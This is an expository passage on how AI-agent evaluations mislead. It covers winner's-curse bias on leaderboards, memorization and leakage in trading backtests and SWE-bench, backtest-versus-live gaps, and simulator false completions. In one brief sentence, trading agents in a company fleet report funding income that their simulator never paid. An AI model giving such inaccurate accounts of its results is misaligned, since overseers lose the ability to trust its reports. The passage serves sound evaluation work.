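Leaderboards pick a winner from many attempts in public, so outsiders can measure some of the bias this creates. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined 14 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, which METR used in its study of maintainers. Using every model's result on every task, they ranked the models on a random batch of tasks and compared the winner's score on that batch with its score on the full set. They repeated this thousands of times and calculated how much higher the winner's batch score was on average. They then scaled this figure down for the full benchmark, where luck matters less because there are more tasks.

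Two of the 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified tied for first place at 79.2%, and the correction lowered their score to 78.3%. If all 173 entries had been equally good and their luck had been independent, the expected bias would have been about 5 points. The correction was smaller because most entries had no real chance of winning and because the leaders tended to pass and fail the same problems.

A correction of 0.9 points is much smaller than the 24 points that METR's maintainers took off, but it matters for comparing models. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Together the 13 rises add up to much more than 0.9 points, so the year's progress was real, but some individual records may have been luck. Thirteen models scored too close to the leaders for the benchmark to separate them reliably. A firm could reasonably choose among those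 thirteen by price.

Smaller benchmarks had larger errors:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% |
| Tau2 Retail (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 82.0% |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% |
| LiveBench (following instructions) | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% |

To check the method, Xu and colleagues chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7. But it accounts only for luck in which tasks the benchmark includes. The prompts and tool set-ups that each team tried before submitting an entry don't appear on the leaderboard, so the true bias may be larger.

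In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured attempts of this less visible kind by having small language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a fixed set of test tasks. Compared with scores on 600 tasks that the loop never used, the final test score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 test tasks and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

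Most of the rewrites did harm, and after the first round only 4% to 39% improved on the instructions they would have replaced. On 16 tasks, the winner's real lead over the other versions in its round was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. Hu and Tang also tested two existing tools that search for better prompts automatically. With 16 test tasks, one reported gains that were as much as 26 points too high, and the other as much as 7. A developer who uses such a tool may make hundreds of attempts without counting them.

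A bias of a few points can also reverse a decision. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven models on university-level exam questions. When they scored the winning prompt on the same questions they had used to select it, the result was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference figure. In one case, tuning appeared to raise a model's math score from 19.6% to 21.4%, but the reference figure for the tuned version was 19.3%. A developer would have adopted a change that did nothing or made things slightly worse. Part of the gap arises because the reference is an average over several good prompts, not the score of a single winner. Each question had one answer, and the bias could be larger or smaller for an agent that acts over many steps.

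### Logs, fresh tasks and sealed tests

The easiest remedy is to record every attempt. AQR's *Machine Learning* calls disclosing the discarded results the key to the problem, since a reader who knows about them can work out how likely the winner is to be a fluke. Software can keep the record automatically. In *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), where language models search for trading strategies, every candidate has to go through one evaluation program, so the log includes them all. A shop could do the same by letting its sandbox run only through a script that saves the prompt, the model, the tools and the result on each task. It could then also use the results for each task to apply Xu and colleagues' method, which accounts for versions that pass and fail the same tasks.

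Correcting for every attempt in a complete log can set the threshold too high to be useful. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) counted 545 attempts and had only 139 days of test data, so a strategy needed a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 annualized, to pass. None came close, and a strategy with a true annualized Sharpe ratio of 1 would almost certainly have failed too. More data would have lowered the threshold, but no correction can separate skill from luck with so little data. A log also can't include attempts that a vendor doesn't disclose.

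Retesting the winner on fresh tasks removes the need to count attempts. These tasks weren't used to choose the winner, so its score on them is right on average, however many versions were tried. But collecting and grading enough tasks takes work. For an agent with a success rate near 70%, 100 fresh tasks give a margin of error of about 9 points either way, and narrowing that to 3 points takes about 900. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and final instructions on 64 fresh tasks removed the average bias in the reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

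The retest works only once for each set of tasks. If the winner disappoints and the shop tries the runner-up on the same tasks, it has started a new search. Bailey and colleagues criticize holding back part of the data in finance for the same reason, because someone who tries enough strategies will eventually find one that does well on both parts. Wiecki advised Quantopian's users to hold back the most recent six months, run the finished strategy on them once, and drop the idea if it failed, though few people will find that easy after months of work.

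A sealed test set makes the rule easier to keep. Someone outside the team holds the tasks, runs the agent and returns only a score. The answers are also less likely to leak into the agent's training or prompts. But the team can't study the agent's failures on those tasks, and the shop has to replace the tasks as its products and policies change. Sealing the test doesn't remove luck, so if twenty teams submit agents to it, the top score will still be too high, as it would be on a public leaderboard.

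Fresh and sealed tasks don't help with anything the sandbox leaves out. If all the simulated customers are honest, adding another 900 like them won't show how the agent handles dishonest ones. Better statistics may not improve the agent either. Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, but over whole runs these did no better than keeping the highest-scoring version.

A shop with 500 old requests has to split them between choosing an agent and checking the choice. It might use 300 to compare versions and hold back the other 200 until it has picked a winner. If the winner scored 84% on those 200, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way. The shop needs roughly 83% to break even, so it still wouldn't know whether the agent makes money.

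## Check whether the agent already knew the answers

Holding back tasks until the end guards against luck only if the tasks are also new to the agent. A language model is trained on much of the public internet up to its training cutoff, the date its training text ends. A model asked to trade as though it were February 2020 may have been trained on text showing that stocks crashed in March and recovered by August. This is an example of leakage, which is any information in a test that the agent would not have in live use.

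Ordinary backtests have a simpler version of this problem, called look-ahead error. A rule might buy at Monday's closing price because of a profit figure that the company published on Tuesday. The mistake is in the data or the code, so a programmer can find and fix it. A model's memory is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and filtering the data can't remove it. *What survives honest evaluation?* gives its agent only tools that can't reach future data, but the model could still propose a strategy because it remembers what did well. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, a review of 18 studies, that telling a model to ignore later events has limits too.

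### How later information gets into a backtest

Models remember detailed market history from their training text. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked three models 2,000 questions about American stocks between January 2022 and June 2023. Average scores ranged from 85% on prices, where full marks required an answer within 1%, to 93% on how stocks had reacted to events.

An agent that searches the web during a backtest can also find articles from after the simulated date. Its saved notes cause the same problem if it wrote them after that date. Xu, Wang and colleagues add that a database may contain a corrected profit figure that nobody had at the time.

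A backtest can trade on news before it is published even when every headline has the right date. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested a rule that bought a stock for a day after good earnings news and bet against it after bad news. With headlines matched to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But many companies report just after the market closes at 4 p.m., so the backtest often traded at the 4 p.m. price on news that came out later. When Wang used publication times and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

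Seeing the evening's headlines early didn't help the AI agents in the same study. Their orders still went through at the next opening price, which already reflected the news. The rule's apparent profit depended on both the early headline and the old price.

The list of stocks can leak information before any trading starts. Wang's benchmark uses 56 of today's largest American companies. Equal investments in all 56 returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, because the list leaves out companies that shrank or disappeared. To allow for this, Wang compares each trade against a random stock from the same sector of the list. Xu, Wang and colleagues describe a less obvious leak in the testing of an agent called FinCon. Its developers chose only stocks with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods, so the amount of news about a stock during the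 test period helped decide whether it was included.

### What remained of the reported profits

To see how much memory might help, *Profit Mirage* ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training cutoff was October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks in the middle six months of 2021 and again in the second half of 2024. The market rose by about 13.5% in both periods, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second period and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

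That pattern fits memorization but doesn't prove it. Two periods can have the same overall return even if different stocks did well in each, and six months is too short to rule out luck. The five agents also shared a model and a list of stocks, so they count as fewer than five independent tests.

Another experiment in the paper gives stronger evidence because it changed what the models knew while keeping the market the same. The researchers trained two small models on financial data from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On data that neither model was trained on, accuracy fell by about a fifth.

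But memory may not be the main reason reported profits shrink. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested two agents, FinMem and FinAgent, with a system they built called FINSABER. The original papers had tested each agent on five or six stocks for six months. FinMem's developers reported a 62% gain on Tesla shares. When Li, Kim and colleagues repeated the test over the same months, FinMem gained 20% with one model and 5% with another.

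The extended test covered 2004–2024 and used more than 100 stocks from the S&P 500 lists of the time, including companies that later disappeared. With stocks picked at random, buying and holding had a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, against 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. Neither agent showed statistically significant alpha, the return not explained by its exposure to the market. When the system picked recent winners instead, FinAgent earned 14.0% a year against 9.9% for buying and holding, but its Sharpe ratio was much lower.

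The models' training data probably covered most of those years, which should have helped them. They still trailed a passive investor, so the short periods and the choice of famous stocks probably explain more of the original results than memory does.

Wang's benchmark, from November 2026, separates skill from exposure more directly. Six small and mid-size models traded in three market periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the decline of 2022, and the rise of 2026. They saw each headline only after the minute it was published and placed orders once a week. In the median of 91 runs, exposure to the market and to styles such as momentum accounted for 78% of the return.

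The 2022 results show how easily low market exposure can pass for skill. The S&P 500 fund lost 18.6% over the period, and every model beat it by at least 10 percentage points on average, mostly by keeping more than half its money in cash. In 2026, when the market rose, the same approach left every model behind the fund.

No run had significant alpha, but the margin of error for a single run was about 14 percentage points a year, so one run is weak evidence that an agent lacked skill. The average over all runs was −2.3% a year, with a range of −4.7% to 0.1%, which suggests the agents had little skill. Their trades did about as well as random stocks from the same sector. These models used public information and one general prompt, so an agent with private data or a tested signal could do better.

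Some of the models recalled 2022 well. GPT-5.6 Luna's guesses about which stocks had done best that year had a correlation of 0.69 with what happened, where 0 would mean no recall and 1 a perfect ranking. Yet its forecasts for 2022 were no better when it was given the companies' real names. A model can therefore recall the answers without using them, so a quiz about the past can't by itself show how much a score is inflated.

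### What a trading report must disclose

Xu, Wang and colleagues checked what their 18 studies disclosed, leaving out those to which a question didn't apply:

| What the report must state | Papers that fully did |
|---|---|
| When each input became available, and how decisions became trades | 0 of 14 |
| Each model's version and training cutoff for every test period, or another control for memory | 0 of 16 |
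| How and when the researchers chose the stocks | 0 of 14 |
| Fees and at least one other trading cost | 0 of 14 |
| How they chose the final set-up, and the spread over at least three full runs | 0 of 16 |
| Separate results for at least two kinds of market period | 6 of 14 |

In the review's text, the count for the last row is only four papers. Eleven of the 16 papers disclosed nothing about model memory. The reviewers picked the studies by hand, so the counts don't describe the whole field. Without a disclosure, a reader can't tell whether a return was too high.

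*The Alpha Illusion*, which Ye, Han and colleagues published in May 2026, reaches a similar conclusion. The newsletter harbourfrontquant, in *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, quotes it as concluding that public evidence can't yet separate predictive ability from leakage, missing costs and short samples. Ye and colleagues want each paper to make clear whether it offers a backtest, a prototype or a system ready for real money. Xu, Wang and colleagues cite the paper's reproduction of one agent, in which costs alone cut the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22. They add that nobody can reconstruct the figure from its published results.

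### Public fixes and old refund records

Coding benchmarks are especially prone to leakage because their tasks often come from public projects. METR's study used SWE-bench Verified, and the fixes for all the benchmark's problems are public. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix for at least some tasks.

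OpenAI also audited 27.6% of the benchmark, choosing tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 of the 500 tasks, had tests that rejected working solutions. On their own, such tests make scores too low. But a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that accepts only that fix, while a model that works out a different solution fails. Nobody can say how much of the rise in the best score, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, came from memory.

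This also complicates METR's result. A fix the agent remembers is one that maintainers have already accepted, so it would pass both the review and the grader. On new problems, both scores could be lower, and the gap between them could differ.

The test environment can also contain the answer. A coding sandbox gives the agent a copy of the project from before the fix. If that copy includes the project's later history, the agent can look up the change that solved the problem. A tester may also leave the grading tests or a file of expected answers in a folder the agent can open.

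The refund shop's old requests are unlikely to be in a model's training text, but the agent could easily find the answers in the shop's own database. If the shop builds the sandbox from today's records, an order from March may already be marked "refunded", with a note explaining the decision. An agent that reads the note will agree with the staff every time. The shop should restore each record to its state when the customer first wrote in, and use the refund policy from that day. It should also keep the requests that staff never resolved, because leaving them out would bias the test, just as leaving out failed companies biases a test of a trading strategy.

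Whether something counts as leakage depends on what the agent can access in live use. If a coding agent will be allowed to search the web, finding a known fix during the test isn't leakage. But a bug reported this morning may have no known fix, so a test full of old bugs will still make the agent look too good.

### Testing for leakage

The first check is to use tasks from after the model's training cutoff. If the cutoff is accurate, neither the tasks nor their solutions can be in the training text, but testers usually have to rely on the vendor's stated date. The supply of clean tasks also shrinks with each new model. Wang's 2026 period began after the cutoffs of three models but was only partly clean for the other three, whose cutoffs fell between January and June 2026. Newer tasks may also be harder, which would lower the score even without leakage.

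A tester can also alter the names and facts in old tasks. In the refund sandbox, the shop could move a purchase date so that the policy requires a refusal instead of a refund. An agent that keeps giving the old answer is either relying on memory or not reading the dates. *Profit Mirage* changed news, prices and company figures, and 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. Those figures could overstate how much the agents relied on memory, because some changes may not have called for a different prediction, and an agent that always chose to hold would keep 100% of its predictions without remembering anything.

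Results from hiding company names are harder to interpret. Wang lists every run, and in the 2020 market GPT-5.6 Luna returned 14.4% on average with real names and 0.9% without them. In 2022, the named runs lost 9.7% and the unnamed ones 3.7%. Luna held more stock in both years when it saw real names, which explains the larger gain in 2020 and the larger loss in 2022. A tester who looked only at 2020 would probably attribute the difference to memory, but a model using its memory of the falling market in 2022 should have done better with names. Hiding names can also fail to conceal a company's identity, since a price chart or a distinctive event may reveal it.

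Searching the agent's log is the best way to check whether it found answers in the test environment. The tester looks for commands that opened the project's later history, pages from after the test date, and text that closely matches the official solution. A short fix may match by coincidence, because there are few sensible ways to write it. The tester can also find some uses of memory in the log. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark on Chinese stocks, agents see only prices and other trading data, so any reasoning about a company's brand or industry must come from training. But a model can use its memory without mentioning it, so a clean log doesn't rule out memory use.

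The search needs testing too. Wang's benchmark checks for leaks by replacing all prices and headlines after a given date with random ones and replaying the run. If anything the agent saw before that date changes, future data has leaked. Wang tested this check by planting 48 leaks. The check missed 12 because it examined days when the agent made no decisions, and it caught all 48 once Wang moved it to decision days. The shop could test its search the same way, by adding a few fake "refund approved" notes to its sandbox and seeing whether the search finds them.

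The last check compares the agent with a model that can't have been trained on the answers, such as an older one whose training ended before the tasks appeared. An older model is usually weaker as well, so a gap between their scores could come from ability, memory or both. Testing both models on old and new tasks helps to separate the two. Suppose the current model solves 80% of the old tasks and 60% of the new ones, while the older model, trained before either set existed, solves 50% and 45%. The new tasks seem to be 5 points harder, so memory might explain the other 15 points of the current model's 20-point drop.

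Even then, the extra difficulty might affect the two models differently. With 100 tasks in each set, the margin of error on those 15 points would be about 19 points either way. Cutting that margin to 6 points would take about 1,000 tasks in each set.

The trade publication Hedge Fund Alpha warns that bigger models can be more biased because they memorize more. In Wang's test, the smallest model recalled almost nothing about 2022. A large model's lead over a small one on public tasks may therefore shrink on private ones.

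### Why live tests leave more to luck

An agent can't already know the outcomes of events that haven't happened yet. Several trading benchmarks now test agents on such events, although not all of them trade real money. LiveTradeBench, for example, uses live prices but simulates the trades and leaves out fees and spreads, according to Xu, Wang and colleagues.

The disadvantage is that a live test can't be repeated. LiveTradeBench ran for 50 trading days, and a model released next year can't trade those days live. Over so short a period, luck typically moves an annualized Sharpe ratio by about 2.2 in either direction, so an agent with no skill would score above 2 nearly one time in five. An agent with a true ratio of 1 would need about four years of results before its ratio could be clearly distinguished from zero, and its developer would probably have replaced the model long before then.

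Running several copies of the agent at once solves only part of the problem. In Wang's study, two runs of the same model over the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Averaging the results of many copies would reduce that noise, but all the copies would face the same market, so a year that happened to suit the strategy would improve all their results.

The refund shop is in a better position because its customers mostly act independently of each other. After a month with 10,000 live requests, the margin of error on the agent's accuracy would be less than one percentage point. But the measured accuracy would only describe that month. If a delivery strike or a faulty product caused half the requests, the shop would need to wait for an ordinary month to learn how accurate the agent usually is.

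## Run the same agent in replay, in simulation and live

An agent may do worse live than in its sandbox because conditions have changed since the test, or because the sandbox was inaccurate from the start. A live result alone can't show which. Running the same agent over the same dates in replay, in simulation and live helps to tell the two apart.

In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison on a cryptocurrency exchange. They first backtested 32 trading methods: 24 conventional machine-learning models, two reinforcement-learning programs (which learn by trial and error) and six methods built on language models. They then paper traded 14 of these on the exchange's simulator from June 4 to September 21, 2026. Four of the 14 also traded real money for the last four weeks.

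### What changed between backtest, paper and live

In the first backtest, which used 2025 prices, 23 of the 24 machine-learning models made money and none of the other methods did. In paper trading in 2026, only two of the eight machine-learning models still in the experiment made money, while all six of the other methods did.

A change in set-up may explain some of that reversal. In the 2025 backtest, the general-purpose language models DeepSeek and Qwen took positions worth ten times the money behind them. In paper trading the multiple was two, and a cap kept their total positions below 60% of the account. When a position is worth ten times the stake, a 10% fall in price wipes out the stake, so their 2025 losses of 43% and 69% are little help in judging the 2026 version.

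A second backtest, over the same dates as the paper trading, gives a cleaner comparison. Its returns differed from the paper returns by 6.25 percentage points on average, and 10 of the 14 methods did better on paper. Fees were the same in both, so the paper returns weren't just the backtest returns minus some costs. The median difference was 3.4 points. Qwen, which returned 11.4% in the backtest and 37.8% on paper, raised the average considerably.

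Qwen's result probably came from holding different positions in the backtest and in paper trading, rather than from better prices. Its volatility was 21% in the backtest and 39% on paper, and a different price for each trade would hardly change how much an account swings from day to day. The positions could differ because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Yu and colleagues averaged three runs for each language-model backtest, which would also smooth out some of the swings, but they report no repeat runs for paper or live trading.

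The four live methods had these returns between August 24 and September 21:

| Method | Backtest | Paper | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (machine learning) | −2.3% | −0.5% | −0.3% |
| TRA (machine learning) | −9.2% | −10.8% | −14.7% |
| XGBoost (machine learning) | −3.6% | 0.3% | −0.8% |
| Qwen (language model) | 6.2% | 10.1% | 3.7% |

Three of the four did worse live than on paper, by as much as 6.38 points. None came close to Bitcoin, which rose 11.6%.

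Much of the disappointing live performance had causes other than the switch to real money. LSTM gained 34% over the whole paper period but lost 0.5% on paper in the last four weeks. The researchers had picked the four methods for their high alpha up to August 23, so some of that early success was probably luck. Anyone who compared LSTM's early paper record with its live result would have blamed live trading for a fall that also happened on paper.

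On average, paper trading predicted the live results better than the backtest did, but how much better depended on the measure. The error in alpha fell from 58.9 points in the backtest to 28.5 in paper trading (both are annualized, which makes them look large). The error in the Sharpe ratio also fell by about half, from 1.91 to 0.94, but the error in raw return fell only about 9%, from 3.2 points to 2.9.

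The backtest was the better guide for Qwen on all three measures. This matters for testing AI agents because Qwen was the only language model that traded live.

### Delays, prices and the limits of four weeks

Yu and colleagues also measured how long each order took and how far its price was from the intended one. Their price figures are inconsistent. In the text, the average gap for the four live methods grows from 0.31% on paper to 1.86% live, but the table gives the live figures in per mille (tenths of a percent).

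Qwen's price gap was 1.1 per mille (0.11%) going by the table, but 1.1% going by the text. Per mille is almost certainly right, because Qwen's live orders took 151 seconds on average, and at Bitcoin's volatility that month the price would typically have moved about 0.09% in that time.

The average gap grew from about 0.03% on paper to 0.19% live, while the average delay rose only from 39 to 47 seconds. The longer delay can't explain much of a sixfold increase. The simulator may have filled orders closer to the quoted price than the real market did.

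Still, worse prices don't easily explain Qwen's 6.4-point shortfall. Its price gap was about 0.1 points wider live than on paper. Even if every gap went against it, Qwen would have had to trade about 67 times the value of its account in four weeks to lose that much. It probably made different decisions in the two accounts. Its prompt included its current positions and up to five recent decisions, so one early difference could have changed many later decisions.

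The 14 paper-traded methods with longer delays didn't tend to have larger differences between backtest and paper returns. Delays ranged from about 19 seconds for the machine-learning models to nearly nine minutes for the language-model agents with memory, but their correlation with the differences in returns was only 0.05. With only 14 methods, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.56. Delay may also have mattered little here because most of the language models made a decision only every four hours or once a day.

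A test of four methods over four weeks can't establish how large the gap between paper and live trading usually is. Even if live trading made no difference, at least three of the four methods would do worse live nearly a third of the time by chance. The average shortfall was 2.8 points, with a margin of error of about 4.6 points. All four methods also traded in the same rising market. The paper says in one place that five methods went live but gives results for four, a discrepancy that matters with so few methods.

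### What a paper-trading engine assumes

The designers of a paper-trading engine, the software that simulates trades, have to choose what price each order gets, how much of it is filled and what it costs to hold the position. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) disclose these choices for more than 500 AI agents run by their company, DXRG. From June to August 2026, the agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire. Most of the agents used simulated money.

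Every simulated order went through at the current market price, with no slippage. The engine also left out funding, the regular payments between traders that keep a perpetual future close to the price of the underlying asset. About 78% of the agents' new positions were bets that the price would rise. Traders who make that bet usually pay funding when most other traders also expect a rise, so leaving it out probably made the agents' results look better.

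The engine also liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have. Liquidation is the forced closing of a position when losses have used up most of the trader's deposit. A simulated position could therefore survive a deep loss and recover after the exchange would have closed it.

The fleet still lost about $217,000 between June 8 and July 26. The loss is fairly convincing because the assumptions were so generous, whereas a profit could have come from those assumptions rather than from the agents' trading. The engine also couldn't show how prices change when many agents buy the same thing at once, as they did in an earlier DXRG fleet.

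Brokers' simulators use other rules. According to *Paper Trading*, the documentation for the American broker Alpaca's simulator, the simulator ignores market impact and doesn't compare the size of an order with the number of shares on offer. If 500 shares are available at the best price, an order for 10,000 can still be filled completely at that price. Interactive Brokers' simulator uses only the best quote and rejects the rest of a partly filled market order, according to the firm's *Paper Trading Account* (2021). A real exchange would normally fill the rest at worse prices. The same strategy could therefore do well in one simulator and badly in another.

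A simulator with looser rules than the live system can also hide the worst outcomes. According to tastyfx's *How does a demo account differ from a live account?*, the company's demo accounts keep losing trades open after the money to cover them has run out, while its live accounts may close them.

Some assumptions make paper trading look worse than live trading. Alpaca's simulator pays no dividends, and it randomly splits 10% of orders so that users can test whether their programs can handle this. In the forum thread *Paper Trading market orders fill delay*, a user complained that a paper order took almost five minutes to fill. An Alpaca employee blamed the deliberate splits and said that half of a sample of real orders had filled within 7 milliseconds. If the refund shop makes 10% of sandbox payments time out but only 0.1% time out in live use, its agent's overall score will also be too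 low.

Benchmarks that combine live prices with simulated trades rely on assumptions too. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) assumes that the agents' trades are too small to move prices. In *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025), each agent makes one decision a day, which updates a simulated portfolio. The paper defines holding as keeping the current position, which can gain or lose money that day, but the published formula gives a return of zero whenever an agent holds.

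### Late, partial, repeated and false completions

A sandbox for a refund agent contains the same kind of assumptions. When the agent sends a refund, the sandbox usually processes it immediately, in full and only once, then reports the result correctly. A live system can process the refund late, in part or more than once, and can report the wrong result.

If the payment system is slow, the agent may tell a customer that the refund failed just before it goes through. An action can also succeed only in part. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions in the DXRG fleet opened without the protective order meant to close them at a set loss or profit, because the system had hit a quota. In the shop, the agent might pay a refund but fail to cancel the replacement that was about to ship.

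To prevent double refunds after a timeout, many payment systems accept an idempotency key, a label that lets them recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested what agents do when the confirmation goes missing. Leading models told to act exactly once made duplicates in 0.5% of cases, because they checked before trying again. Weaker models made duplicates in 18%. In another comparison, letting every action accept a key reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. Software that automatically resent the agent's failed requests lowered the share of actions done exactly once from 72% to 50%.

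The wording of a tool's instructions can matter as much as the tool. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and an extra one. When the instructions called the extra key a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions. When they called it an "Alternative key string", Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40. Two related models got all 40 right. A sandbox with tidied-up instructions could therefore miss a serious fault, or create one that live use doesn't have.

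Finally, a system can report success when the action failed. In one of DXRG's tests, 14.9% of tool calls returned an error message inside a normal response, so the connection reported success even though the call had failed. Some agents in the fleet also reported funding income, although their simulator never paid any. Barton and colleagues therefore judge experiments by reconstructed trades and ignore the profits agents claim.

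### What a camera saw in a smart home

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, measured how often a simulator's "done" holds in a real home. They sent matching commands to simulated smart lights and real ones, and pointed a camera at the real ones. The simulator passed all 240 trials in the main test of single lights, but the real results depended on what the researchers checked:

| Check on the real light | Failures in 240 trials |
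|---|---|
| Completion, as the command returned | 240 |
| State reported by the software | 20 |
| Light seen by the camera | 42 |
| Final state, once everything had settled | 0 |

The failures caught on camera all followed commands to turn a light off. A fraction of a second later, the light was still on, sometimes after the software had reported it as off. Every light eventually went off, so a test that checked only the final state would have missed these failures.

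The right time to check an action's result depends on what the agent does next. A brief delay in a lamp's response is harmless, but a payment system may accept a refund on Monday and deliver the money on Thursday. An agent that checks on Monday could wrongly tell the customer that the money has arrived. Timing can also change scores in a simulator. In the one Zhan and colleagues used, waiting three seconds before grading raised one agent's success rate on gradual lighting changes from 44% to 62%.

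The false passes also appeared when a live agent chose the actions. Of 32 trials that the simulator passed, camera footage showed 12 failures, and again every light reached the right final state. The agent could also receive wrong information. Opening and closing a door 20 times produced 85 recorded events, so an agent that counted events would have badly overestimated how often someone used the door.

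Adding a second simulator didn't help, because it gave the same result as the first on every trial that both could evaluate. Requiring both to pass lowered the rate of false passes by 1.25 points, but only because the second simulator couldn't evaluate a quarter of the trials. Two simulators with the same blind spot will make the same mistakes, and this could easily happen if the refund shop used a second language model to play its customers.

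The size of the gap depended heavily on the equipment. At two other sites, Zhan and colleagues found no false passes for completion, reported state or final state in 200 trials, because the software there waited for the device to confirm before reporting a change. They couldn't judge the split-second checks with the cameras at those sites. The study covers only simple devices, mostly lights, in a few buildings, so its failure rates don't carry over to other systems.

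### Designing a paired trial

In a paired trial, an agent does the same or matched tasks in the sandbox and live. The refund shop could handle a month of requests live, with its usual safeguards, then run copies through the sandbox. It could also replay the recorded conversations and ask the agent for its next step at each point. Replay uses real customers' words, but it stops being realistic once the agent asks a question the customer never answered.

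The shop should hold these things fixed:

1. The agent, including its model version, instructions, tools, permissions and spending limits.
2. The starting records. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated and real tools on the same snapshot of the data, since a simulator can fail just because a user's record is missing.
3. The requests and the order in which they arrive.
4. The grader and the time of the check, whether that is one second or thirty days after the action.

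It should then log the following for every request, including those the agent never finishes:

1. Everything the agent saw, and when it saw it.
2. The action it intended, recorded before it sent the request.
3. The full response, including any error inside a message marked as successful.
4. The actual effect, taken from a separate record such as the bank's.
5. The state some weeks later, after complaints and reversed payments.

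To learn how much two runs differ by chance, the shop should also run an identical copy of the agent in the sandbox. In the DXRG fleet, agents with identical instructions ended about $3,500 apart. In another comparison there, moving the schedule by 15 minutes turned an $88 loss into a $21 gain. If sandbox and live results differ by no more than this kind of spread, the shop needs no further explanation.

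Matching averages can hide large differences. If the agent gets 84 of 100 requests right in both settings, the two results could still disagree on as many as 32 requests. The trading platform QuantConnect runs a backtest alongside every live strategy, and its *Live Reconciliation* uses two measures to catch such differences: the correlation between the two sets of returns and the size of the difference between them. Correlation alone isn't enough because returns can rise and fall together while one set is much larger than the other.

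To tell a changed world from a flawed simulator, the shop can run the new requests through the old sandbox. Suppose its agent scored 90% on requests from March and 84% live in October:

| March requests in sandbox | October requests in sandbox | October requests live | Main reason for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 84% | The requests changed, or the March score was lucky |
| 90% | 89% | 84% | The sandbox is too easy |

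One of the crypto methods, a machine-learning model called GATs, resembles the first row. It gained 72% in the 2025 backtest, then lost 16% in the backtest for summer 2026 and 9% on paper over the same months. Nearly all of the change appeared between the two backtests, so it came from a change in the market or from luck in the first test rather than from the switch to paper trading.

If the results look more like the second row, the shop can replay the live agent's recorded actions in the sandbox without running the agent again. If a refund instruction that failed live succeeds in the replay, the sandbox's payment system is wrong. If the replay gives the same results as live use, the agent must have acted differently in its own sandbox run. The shop can then look for the first step where the live and sandbox logs differ, and check whether the agent saw a different message or made a different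 choice given the same message.

Small timing differences can greatly change behavior. QuantConnect's *Reconciliation* describes a rule that acts only at exactly 9:30:15. The rule can work in a backtest but never run live, because live timestamps include fractions of a second. The guide *Debugging Backtesting and Live Discrepancies* recommends that traders measure delays on their own systems. The shop should likewise measure its payment system's delays and reproduce them in the sandbox.

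After each repair, the shop should compare the sandbox with a new month of live results. If it keeps adjusting the sandbox until the results match October's, it may only have fitted the sandbox to chance events in that month.

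## Check who is on the other side

A shop's sandbox can reproduce its payment system's delays and errors exactly and still simulate customers who differ from the real ones. Traders have a similar problem with the people who accept their offers. Anyone can accept, but the most eager are often those who know the price is wrong and gain at the trader's expense. Economists call this adverse selection.

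### When a filled order is bad news

Suppose a trader offers to buy 100 shares at $50.00 while the price is $50.03. A simple simulator fills the order as soon as the price touches $50.00. In a real market, other buyers may be ahead in the queue. If a few shares sell at $50.00 and the price bounces back, those buyers get them and the trader misses a good purchase. If bad news sends the price down to $49.90, everyone in the queue gets shares, including the trader. The trader ends up with all of the bad purchases and only some of the good ones.

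*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market with Heterogeneously Informed Traders* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) shows how this affects prices. In its model, a dealer can't tell informed traders from the rest. Say a stock is equally likely to be worth $49 or $51, and 30% of traders know which. The others buy or sell at random. Informed traders buy only when the stock is worth $51, so 65% of buy orders arrive when it is worth $51, and the shares the dealer sells are worth $50.30 on average. A dealer who sells at $50.10 charges more than the stock's average value of $50 but still loses an average of 20 cents a share. To break even, the dealer has to sell at $50.30 and buy at $49.70.

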